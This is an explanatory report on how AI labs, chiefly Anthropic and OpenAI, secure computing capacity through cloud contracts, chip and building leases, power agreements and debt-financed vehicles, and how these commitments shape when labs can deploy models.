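# How compute leases and financing affect which AI labs can deploy models, and when

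## How do AI labs get their computing power?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The two largest independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and SpaceX each run their own lab. All five depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their compute and rent the rest from cloud companies. Their contracts usually run for several years and often cover data centres still under construction, so the contracts each lab signed a year or two ago strongly affect what it can train or sell now.

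### One stock of chips, three uses

Compute comes from accelerators, chips designed for the parallel arithmetic in AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, but Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit Epoch AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge accelerators. It needs specialised memory, mostly from three suppliers, and lithography machines, which come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies, and the leaders of most major AI firms have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

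The most familiar use of the chips is training, in which a lab builds a model by running enormous quantities of data through it. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of processors and weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Before a lab commits to a run of that size, it tests many ideas in smaller experiments, which also need chips. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The remaining use is inference, running a finished model to answer users.

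The same accelerators can do all three jobs, so chips that are serving customers are unavailable to researchers. Lennart Heim, a compute policy specialist interviewed by Scientific American, prefers to divide the total into research-and-development compute and serving compute. Training continues around the clock, while demand for inference peaks when people are awake. Inference demand grows with both the number of users and how much each of them uses AI. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the lab needs close to a hundred times the compute for inference. According to reported figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, research had the larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs.

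### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies usually describe data centres by the electric power they can draw, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can hold. A gigawatt is a billion watts. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have supplied about 1.5 million average American homes. It is often unclear whether an announced figure covers only the computing equipment ("IT power") or the whole facility, including cooling. A facility can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment.

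Power is also a poor guide to how much arithmetic the chips can do, because newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI (2026) therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

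One gigawatt of IT power can run about 688,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,275 watts for each H100 and its share of the server, plus 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts per chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them but yields far more compute. Amazon's Trainium2, a smaller chip, falls between the two in compute per gigawatt.

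| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 688,000 | 1.00 | 688,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148,000 | 0.66 | 754,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 478,000 | 2.53 | 1,210,000 |

If the gigawatt covered the whole facility, and the facility drew 1.4 times as much power as its computers, 714 megawatts would be left for computing. The GB200 total would then fall to about 865,000 H100e.

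H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed, which can be misleading, particularly for inference. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two labs with equal H100e may therefore be able to serve quite different numbers of users if one has newer chips.

### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Anthropic rents chiefly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. The other three labs, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), get most of their compute from a parent company, which may need its chips for other purposes. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million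 Nvidia H100 chips, about a quarter of the world total. It rents much of this capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also needs capacity for its own products. Meta uses a large share of its chips to select the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

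The estimates below cover the computing power each lab could use at the end of 2025, whoever owned it. All are outside estimates, and the quality of the evidence behind them varies widely.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip holdings and a guess at DeepMind's share |
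| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip holdings and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosures that it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that these figures refer to IT power. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time, and converts each type as in the example above. It then repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. The median is the middle result, and the range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. A second calculation,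 based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close enough to the first estimate to give some confidence in it.

Epoch AI had no such disclosure for Anthropic, so its estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Press reports of spending suggest a lower figure. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, whereas its power according to the memo was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, which would explain the gap. The physical evidence supports the higher figure, because two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium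 chips, and it also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs. The ranges for the two labs overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead, partly because it had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

DeepMind's figure involves much more guesswork. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models take 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100e up and running, which gives DeepMind about 1.6 million. But DeepMind's true share could be anything from a third to two-thirds, so nobody outside Google can say whether it had more compute than OpenAI. SpaceXAI is much easier to estimate, because most of its chips sit in two well-documented data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. (The September launch post put it slightly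 lower, at 615,000.)

Estimates of a lab's computing power also depend on whether they count the chips that cloud companies use to run the lab's models for their own customers. The lab may not be able to switch these chips to research. The estimate for Anthropic includes them because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue from these services. The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips that Microsoft used in this way because OpenAI did not pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such chips could change either lab's total by 10 to 25%.

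The labs have grown a great deal since then. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from another frontier lab. Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but spending gives some idea of the pace. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that its 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, and he puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May had both labs reaching 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

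### From contract to working capacity

A customer can often get a few hundred to a couple of thousand chips within days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a very large site and its power plant takes two to three. A new chip factory takes four to five years. As a rule, each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Some projects finish faster, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days. Among the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks by satellite, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

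Before construction can start, a developer needs land, permits and a large grid connection, so companies that already have these are valuable partners. A lab can save time by using several of them at once, as Anthropic is doing in its plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity to five sites, which different developers are building in parallel. Google's TPUs for the project arrive separately, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Capacity on this scale comes in instalments, and rent on the buildings begins as each part is ready.

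Chips still have to be installed after they arrive. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after delivery. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were working if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

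A lab's signed contracts can therefore be many times larger than its working capacity. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and early September 2026, according to a count by The Information, a technology news site, cited in 龙's Chinese-language article *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. That is about ten times the capacity OpenAI's memo credited Anthropic with at the end of 2025. *AI*, by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), gives a timetable of 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Grid connections, permits, local opposition and parts shortages could all delay it. Plans also change after building has begun. OpenAI, for example, pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI had been tracking. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) says that by September 2026 both labs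 were reportedly looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts as a stopgap while the gigawatt projects lagged.

Because of the wait, a lab has to order compute for customers it does not yet have. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that a company whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year could go bankrupt if it bought compute expecting that rate to continue and growth slowed to fivefold. If we assume for simplicity that the need for compute grows in step with revenue, a lab that expected tenfold growth and got fivefold would order about 6% too much with a one-month wait, twice what it needed with a one-year wait, and four times what it needed with a two-year wait.

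A lab can underestimate demand as easily as overestimate it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion when 2025 ended and had passed $47 billion by the following May. Almost no large data centre can be built in five months, so the chips to meet that demand had to come from contracts Anthropic had already signed or from companies with working capacity to spare.

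## What does a compute contract oblige a lab to pay?

Compute contracts range from an hour's use of one chip to 20 years of payments on a gas plant. The kind of contract determines what a lab owes if it uses less compute than it expected, and how it can get out of it. Anthropic has had to disclose many of its contract terms in an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The first public version appeared on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic amended it three times in November. OpenAI has not filed an S-1, so most of the public evidence about contract clauses comes from Anthropic.

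### Renting at short notice

Pay-as-you-go rental is the most flexible arrangement. The lab pays by the hour for each accelerator and owes nothing after giving it back. However, the cloud company does not guarantee that the same chips will be available at the same price next month. A lab that needs a large block of chips soon will therefore usually reserve it for a short period and pay for the full reservation.

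Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the November 2 amendment that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. That was about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure for the quarter. Anthropic said that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but it did not say how much more. If the short contracts cost 13% more, for example, Anthropic would have paid about $575 million extra, slightly more than its operating loss for the quarter.

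### Minimum-spend cloud contracts

A lab can sign a minimum-spend contract to secure capacity at a lower price. It promises to spend at least a certain sum with a cloud company over several years, and the cloud company builds or reserves the capacity. Anthropic's largest contracts of this type are with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The figures below come from the November 2 amendment, as reported in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

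| Supplier | Minimum spend | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion | After a material breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion | After a material breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After a material breach that Microsoft fails to fix; also for blocks of capacity it has not delivered |

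The yearly averages are Sean's arithmetic and not a payment schedule. Actual bills will start lower and rise as the suppliers hand over capacity. (Another newsletter, Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, has the Microsoft contract ending in May 2033.)

Anthropic owes all three minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the S-1. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short, it must pay the difference, which lawyers call a true-up. For example, if Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions in the contract. Using less compute therefore saves money only while total spending stays above the minimum. Once a lab expects to fall below it, the next hour of computing costs nothing extra, because the lab would owe that money anyway.

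Anthropic would find it hard to leave these contracts early. It can end one for a material breach, which is a serious failure by the supplier to do what it promised, but only after the supplier has had a chance to fix the problem. A fall in demand for Claude would not count as a breach, and neither would the arrival of cheaper chips elsewhere. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity, or tranche, that Microsoft has not delivered. This could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

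A signed minimum entitles a supplier such as Google to future payments, but the supplier collects them only as it builds, powers and hands over the capacity. If a Google site is a year late, Anthropic pays later and goes without the compute in the meantime.

Some large cloud contracts have much weaker minimums. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, but either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would spend if the contracts ran their full term, whereas the $110.0 billion for Amazon is the least it can spend if Amazon meets its obligations. News reports often list such figures together without distinguishing maximums from minimums.

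In April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic was committing more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. The filed minimum is slightly higher, which is consistent with that report. But dividing the dollars by the gigawatts does not give the price of a gigawatt, because the dollar figure is a minimum and the capacity figure is a maximum. The Google contract is harder to match with earlier reports. Press accounts had put it at $200 billion over five years, while the first S-1 gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven, which Anthropic raised to $121.3 billion a week later. Zinner could not establish whether the press and S-1 figures cover the same agreements.

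### Leases on chips and buildings

Under a cloud contract, the lab buys a service and the cloud company decides how to provide it. A lease gives the lab the use of particular chips or a particular building for a set number of years, and the rent is the same whether the chips are busy or idle. Anthropic now leases more of its chips and buildings itself, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct.

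Chip leases run for about five years. The best-documented one is with Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google make its TPUs. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter, and Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of these fees with interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Anthropic filed the contracts with its S-1 but blacked out many of the numbers, including the price of each chip pod, a large cluster of linked accelerators (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what Anthropic pays per chip.

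Lease payments are comparable to those in the cloud contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent on Anthropic Direct's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Spread evenly, that is about $25 billion a year, more than the average annual minimum for Google. Such leases usually bind the customer to the end of the term, even if a newer chip does the same work for half the price in the third year.

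Buildings last much longer than chips, and some of Anthropic's data-centre arrangements run for 20 years. Anthropic often commits to the building first. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (quoted in Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It can then choose the best chips available when the building is ready, but rent on the building begins whether or not the chips have arrived.

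Regular rent begins when the owner hands over the chips or the building. Until then, accountants call the agreement a lease not yet commenced. Under American accounting rules, a company discloses the future rent on such a lease in the notes to its accounts, and adds the lease to the debts on its balance sheet only when it commences. Anthropic's future rent on these leases, which are due to start between 2026 and 2028, rose from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion at June 30, 2026. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so its purchases reflect very little of its expansion.

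By September 30, the total for leases not yet commenced had reached $451.2 billion. Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), it can terminate some of the leases, and others take effect only if conditions are met, such as the landlord obtaining permits or financing. If a lease is terminated or never takes effect, Anthropic would save the rent but have to find the capacity elsewhere, perhaps at short notice and at the higher prices it paid over the summer.

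### Power

The longest commitments are for electricity. Some of Anthropic's planned data centres will have their own gas-fired power plants, because a grid connection can take years. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of the agreements for dedicated power and data centres have initial terms of 20 years. Their payments rise each year by an agreed amount, called an escalator. At 3% a year, for example, the payment in the twentieth year would be 75% higher than in the first.

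Under these agreements, Anthropic must make fixed payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and must also pay the full cost of fuel, with no upper limit. If a plant burns 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas for each megawatt-hour, every $1 rise in the price of a million BTU adds about $61 million a year to the fuel bill for each gigawatt that runs around the clock. Using less power would presumably reduce that bill.

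A 20-year power agreement will outlast several generations of chips, and the lab has to keep paying even if it later wants its computers elsewhere. The power plant's owner has good reason not to let the lab cancel easily, because a gas plant built for one data centre may have no other buyer for its electricity. A company that leases out chips, by contrast, can take them back and rent them to someone else if the customer stops paying.

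Anthropic has taken on other power costs that are unlike rent. It guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre operator's contract to buy electricity, so it would have to pay if the operator did not. It has also publicly promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. In November it agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered generating equipment, which *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes as the largest of its kind by an AI company. A lab that buys equipment outright has no contract to cancel later, although it may be able to sell the equipment.

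### What the $900.9 billion includes

In its November 10 amendment, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. Most of the total is for compute and the infrastructure that supports it. The figure may have changed again, since Anthropic filed another amendment on November 17. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still includes the standard warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

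Anthropic's payments stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the bill rises from about $71 billion in that year to an average of $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. It then drops to about $30 billion a year because Anthropic has so far signed fewer contracts for the 2030s, not because it plans to use less compute then.

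The filing contains two almost identical figures that are easy to confuse. Leases that have not yet commenced total $451.2 billion, which covers only one type of obligation and includes some payments due after 2030. Anthropic expects to owe $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 under contracts of every type.

Journalists had been publishing much smaller totals. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted deals made before the S-1 became public. Reuters, which had seen a confidential draft, reported at least $518 billion in deals with six partners over a decade. KSL also ran the Reuters story, as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Fortune published two different totals on October 26, the day of the first public filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave $475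 billion for cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion.

Most of the gaps come from differences in what each writer counted. Forlini's range, for instance, combines $417 billion of commitments with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU compute that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its own table of commitments. The eventual payments depend on how much capacity arrives, what it costs and whether certain conditions are met.

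Some of the reporting was also mistaken. Kahn writes that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. That figure is the sum of the three minimums in the first S-1 and the $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. The SpaceXAI amount is a maximum, and Anthropic can cut that contract short, so "at least" is wrong. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. This cannot be right, because Anthropic's commitments at that date were only $54.6 billion of purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. It signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon the following spring. December 31 is the end of Anthropic's financial year, which may explain the confusion.

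The table shows why the published figures cannot simply be added together.

| Layer | Amount | Overlap with other figures | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums | $276.2 billion | Part of the $900.9 billion | Only after a breach the supplier fails to fix, or for undelivered Microsoft capacity |
| Leases not yet commenced at September 30 | $451.2 billion | Part of the $900.9 billion; replaces the $321.4 billion for June 30 | Some of them |
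| Obligations added after June 30 | About $245 billion | Likely repeats amounts in other rows, because it includes amended contracts | Depends on the contract |
| SpaceXAI capacity | Up to $120.5 billion | May repeat part of the row above, because some deals came after June 30 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| TPU compute for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | Outside Anthropic's table of commitments | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

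Adding every row would give more than $1.2 trillion, at least a third above Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion. AIStockWire's ledger of contracts gives a closer estimate than either total of what Anthropic would owe if it stopped using compute tomorrow. It classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including the three hyperscaler minimums, and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The ledger leaves out data-centre leases, so the fixed obligation is probably higher than $441.7 billion.

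AIStockWire leaves the leases out to avoid counting the same money twice. Suppose a neocloud leases a building for $2 billion and sells a lab $10 billion of computing from it. The lab owes $10 billion, part of which the neocloud passes on to its landlord, but adding the two contracts would give $12 billion.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's commitments look similar in size to Anthropic's but are much harder to interpret. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts for OpenAI and, on the same basis, $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Together the two labs account for about 89% of all the contracts it tracks. It compiled the OpenAI list from suppliers' filings and company announcements and counted the contracts at face value, including any "up to" amounts.

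| Supplier | Contract value | Public information on cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | None |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | None |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | None |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Partly cancelable |

The Oracle contract is for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. The Microsoft commitment dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a company. Amazon's figure is its $248 billion total from the two labs minus Anthropic's $110.0 billion. Cerebras makes unusually large AI chips and rents out computers that use them.

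For $688 billion of this, or 94%, the public documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel. AIStockWire rightly warns against taking that omission as a sign that it can. If the Oracle contract resembles Anthropic's agreement with Google, OpenAI owes about $300 billion even if it never uses the chips, but if it resembles the one with SpaceXAI, OpenAI could cancel within months and pay a small fraction of that. The documents also do not show how much of each headline figure is a guaranteed minimum, what OpenAI owes if it falls short, or whether it can drop capacity that arrives late.

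Suppliers' accounts do not fill these gaps, because cloud companies usually report their backlog (the total value of work that customers have signed for but not yet received) without listing every customer. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at September 30. Sean could calculate that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of that backlog only because Anthropic had published the minimum.

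Suppliers seem more likely to name a lab when the contract matters more to them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company than Google, disclosed an agreement worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. The agreement's annual value equals 39% of Akamai's annual revenue, yet Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Google's contract is worth ten times as much a year, but that is only about 4% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, whose filings refer to Anthropic as "a private company". Amazon is an exception because it names Anthropic even though the contract is a tiny part of its revenue. If OpenAI's suppliers do the same, a list built from their filings is likely to be missing some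 contracts.

An obligation is even harder to infer from an announcement made in gigawatts. The five suppliers in the table account for all of the $730.4 billion, so the total includes nothing for OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt campus with SB Energy, an energy developer backed by SoftBank. To value that project, an outsider would need to know how much of the campus OpenAI has agreed to take, when the rent on each part begins, and whether the 10 gigawatts covers only the computers or the whole facility. The last point alone could make a difference of about 3 gigawatts.

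## Who finances the capacity, and on what terms?

A supplier that has signed a contract with a lab still has to finance construction. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is nearly four times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and both labs have signed for many gigawatts. The supplier usually borrows against the lab's promise to pay. Suppose a supplier wants to buy $10 billion of chips and a lab has signed a five-year lease for them. At 6% annual interest, rent of about $2.4 billion a year would repay a loan for the full price by the end of the lease. The supplier needs little money of its own, and the lab gets the chips without buying them.

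But lenders have to trust the lab to pay rent for all five years, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a long record of steady income. Several of the largest deals therefore include an older company that profits from the sale, such as Broadcom or Google, which promises to cover some of the lenders' losses if the lab stops paying rent.

### The $35 billion chip vehicle

In the best-documented deal of this kind, a company called AI XPV Platform buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The company is a special-purpose vehicle, which means it exists only to borrow money, buy specific assets and lease them out. According to Epoch AI, investors have committed $34.5 billion to it. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the deal, and Blackstone and several global banks joined. Anthropic's rent repays the loans with interest, and the lenders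 have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

The lenders release the money in stages as the chips arrive, so the vehicle's debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it. They are due to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027. The debt has three layers, or tranches, with different risks.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment after a default | Broadcom's support |
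|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom pays them any remaining balance, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion and the chips sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $12 billion and another $18 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders would get nothing. The amount Broadcom could owe falls as Anthropic pays its rent.

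The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion of A2 debt, that gap comes to $660 million a year, some of which presumably reaches Anthropic as lower rent. Broadcom's guarantee is worth less than the full $660 million, because part of the gap compensates the B lenders for being repaid last.

### Loans for the buildings

The data centres that will house Anthropic's chips have separate loans. For the five sites in its $50 billion infrastructure plan, project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began. Epoch AI reports that at one of them, Lake Mariner, lenders are providing $3.2 billion at 7.75% to subsidiaries of the developer TeraWulf, which will build and own the site. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent each building for ten years from the day it is ready. Anthropic will pay Fluidstack, Fluidstack will pay the TeraWulf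 subsidiaries, and the subsidiaries will repay the lenders.

Google backs Fluidstack's lease with TeraWulf. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In return, TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire its shares. Google's promise for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building. This may be one reason they charge two percentage points more than the A2 lenders charge on the chips.

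TeraWulf has also signed a 20-year lease directly with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. It expects to hand over the site in late 2027 and early 2028.

### Broadcom's other promises

In October 2026, Broadcom helped arrange a much larger vehicle. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the vehicle will buy Broadcom accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the chips. Blackstone alone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which has a claim on whatever is left after the first-lien lenders are repaid.

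Broadcom's support for this vehicle covers the chips' residual value, which is what they are still worth when the lease ends. New accelerators could make them nearly worthless by then, and Broadcom has agreed to bear some of that risk, up to the amount of the first-lien debt. That debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to a Reuters figure cited in the Korean news report *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026). Broadcom has not disclosed exactly when it would have to pay.

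If the other $19.5 billion is all second-lien debt, lenders without Broadcom's support are supplying 31% of the money, compared with 13% in the first vehicle. They may trust Anthropic more than lenders did a few months earlier, or they may be charging more for the risk.

Broadcom also offers Anthropic credit directly, through the $42 billion line of notes that Anthropic can use instead of cash to pay rent. Rijo found in the contracts filed with the S-1 that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and that the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and left them outstanding for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

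Broadcom could lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes, enough to cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion TPU lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to finance them. Anthropic has already had to put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Some kinds of default would make much of the rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. The notes could therefore help Anthropic through a quarter when cash was short, but might not be available in a serious crisis.

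Broadcom's guarantee, residual value support and notes add up to about $114.5 billion, roughly the $115 billion of revenue it expects from all its AI chips in fiscal 2027. That total is a maximum, and parts of it may cover the same chips, but it is large enough to matter to Broadcom's own lenders. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that several large financings in a short time could increase the company's financial risk.

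### Investments from Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon have invested their own cash in Anthropic. In spring 2026, both agreed to buy non-voting preferred shares immediately and to provide more money later if certain conditions were met. Zinner describes most of the terms, using the first S-1 as the source. The deadline for Amazon's facility comes from an Amazon filing cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

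| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought under the spring agreement | About $10.0 billion | About $5.0 billion |
| Further money on offer | Up to $20 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion |
| Main conditions | Revenue targets, and conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties | Milestones for compute capacity |
| Deadline | December 2030 | 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or about May 2029 |
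| Limit on ownership, which the investor can waive | 14.99% | 12% |

Amazon's money should arrive at about the same time as its chips, when Anthropic's bills for them begin. If the chips are late, the money probably will be too. Google can defer funding tied to revenue targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets, but if its sales fell, the money could be hardest to get just when Anthropic needed it. Both the revenue targets and the amounts of capacity required for Amazon's funding are redacted in the filed contracts.

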